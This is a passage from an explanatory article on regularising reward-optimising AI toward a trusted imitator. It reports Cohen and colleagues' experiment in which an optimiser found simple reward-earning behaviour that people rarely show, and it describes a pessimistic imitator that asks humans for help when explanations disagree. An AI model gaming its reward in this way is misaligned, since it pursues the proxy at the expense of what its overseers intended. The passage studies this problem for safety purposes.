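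When GPT-3.5 Turbo, another language model, compared pairs of conversations, it chose the original model's over the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time and over the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time. These results come from only three training runs per budget, after Cohen and colleagues discarded a fourth 10-nat run that had learned to earn little reward. No people judged the conversations, and the original model had learned from a broad mixture of text rather than from one trusted teacher.

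The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can produce simple behaviour that people rarely show while staying close to the imitator. It does not test whether the best strategies for earning reward are generally simple, which the theorem also requires. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the systems of the time were too weak to show the full failure, and described the result as bad but not catastrophic. Their assessment does not cover the much more capable systems built since.

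### Asking for help when explanations disagree

One proposed remedy is a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps every explanation of the trusted person's behaviour that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these explanations assigns. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, the imitator asks a person what to do.

| | 4 units | 6 units | 60 units | Ask for help |
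|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | |
| Explanation B | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | |
| Explanation C | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.02 | |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.11 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the three explanations and give 60 units a probability of about 1%. The pessimistic imitator gives 60 units zero probability because explanation A rules it out. As long as the pessimistic imitator keeps the true explanation, it never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted person does. Any KL limit relative to this imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit relative to the person. If the person never does something, a policy with a finite KL divergence from the imitator never does it either. Keeping more explanations makes it more likely that the true one is included, but it also leads to more requests for help.

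In theory, the imitator's requests become rare. The sum over all time of the cubed probability of asking is finite, so the imitator can't keep asking at a constant rate. In a new situation, however, the plausible explanations may disagree about everything, and someone must be available to decide. This is possible for hourly insulin doses on a staffed ward, but much harder when decisions must be made in a fraction of a second.

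Nobody can run this imitator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test. They suggest that training several models and comparing their predictions might be a step in the right direction. But all the models might share a mistake. If each of them gives 60 units a probability of at least 1%, so does the pessimistic imitator, and no disagreement between the models reveals the mistake. Cohen and colleagues are therefore reluctant to endorse the approach where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the models cover every relevant explanation.
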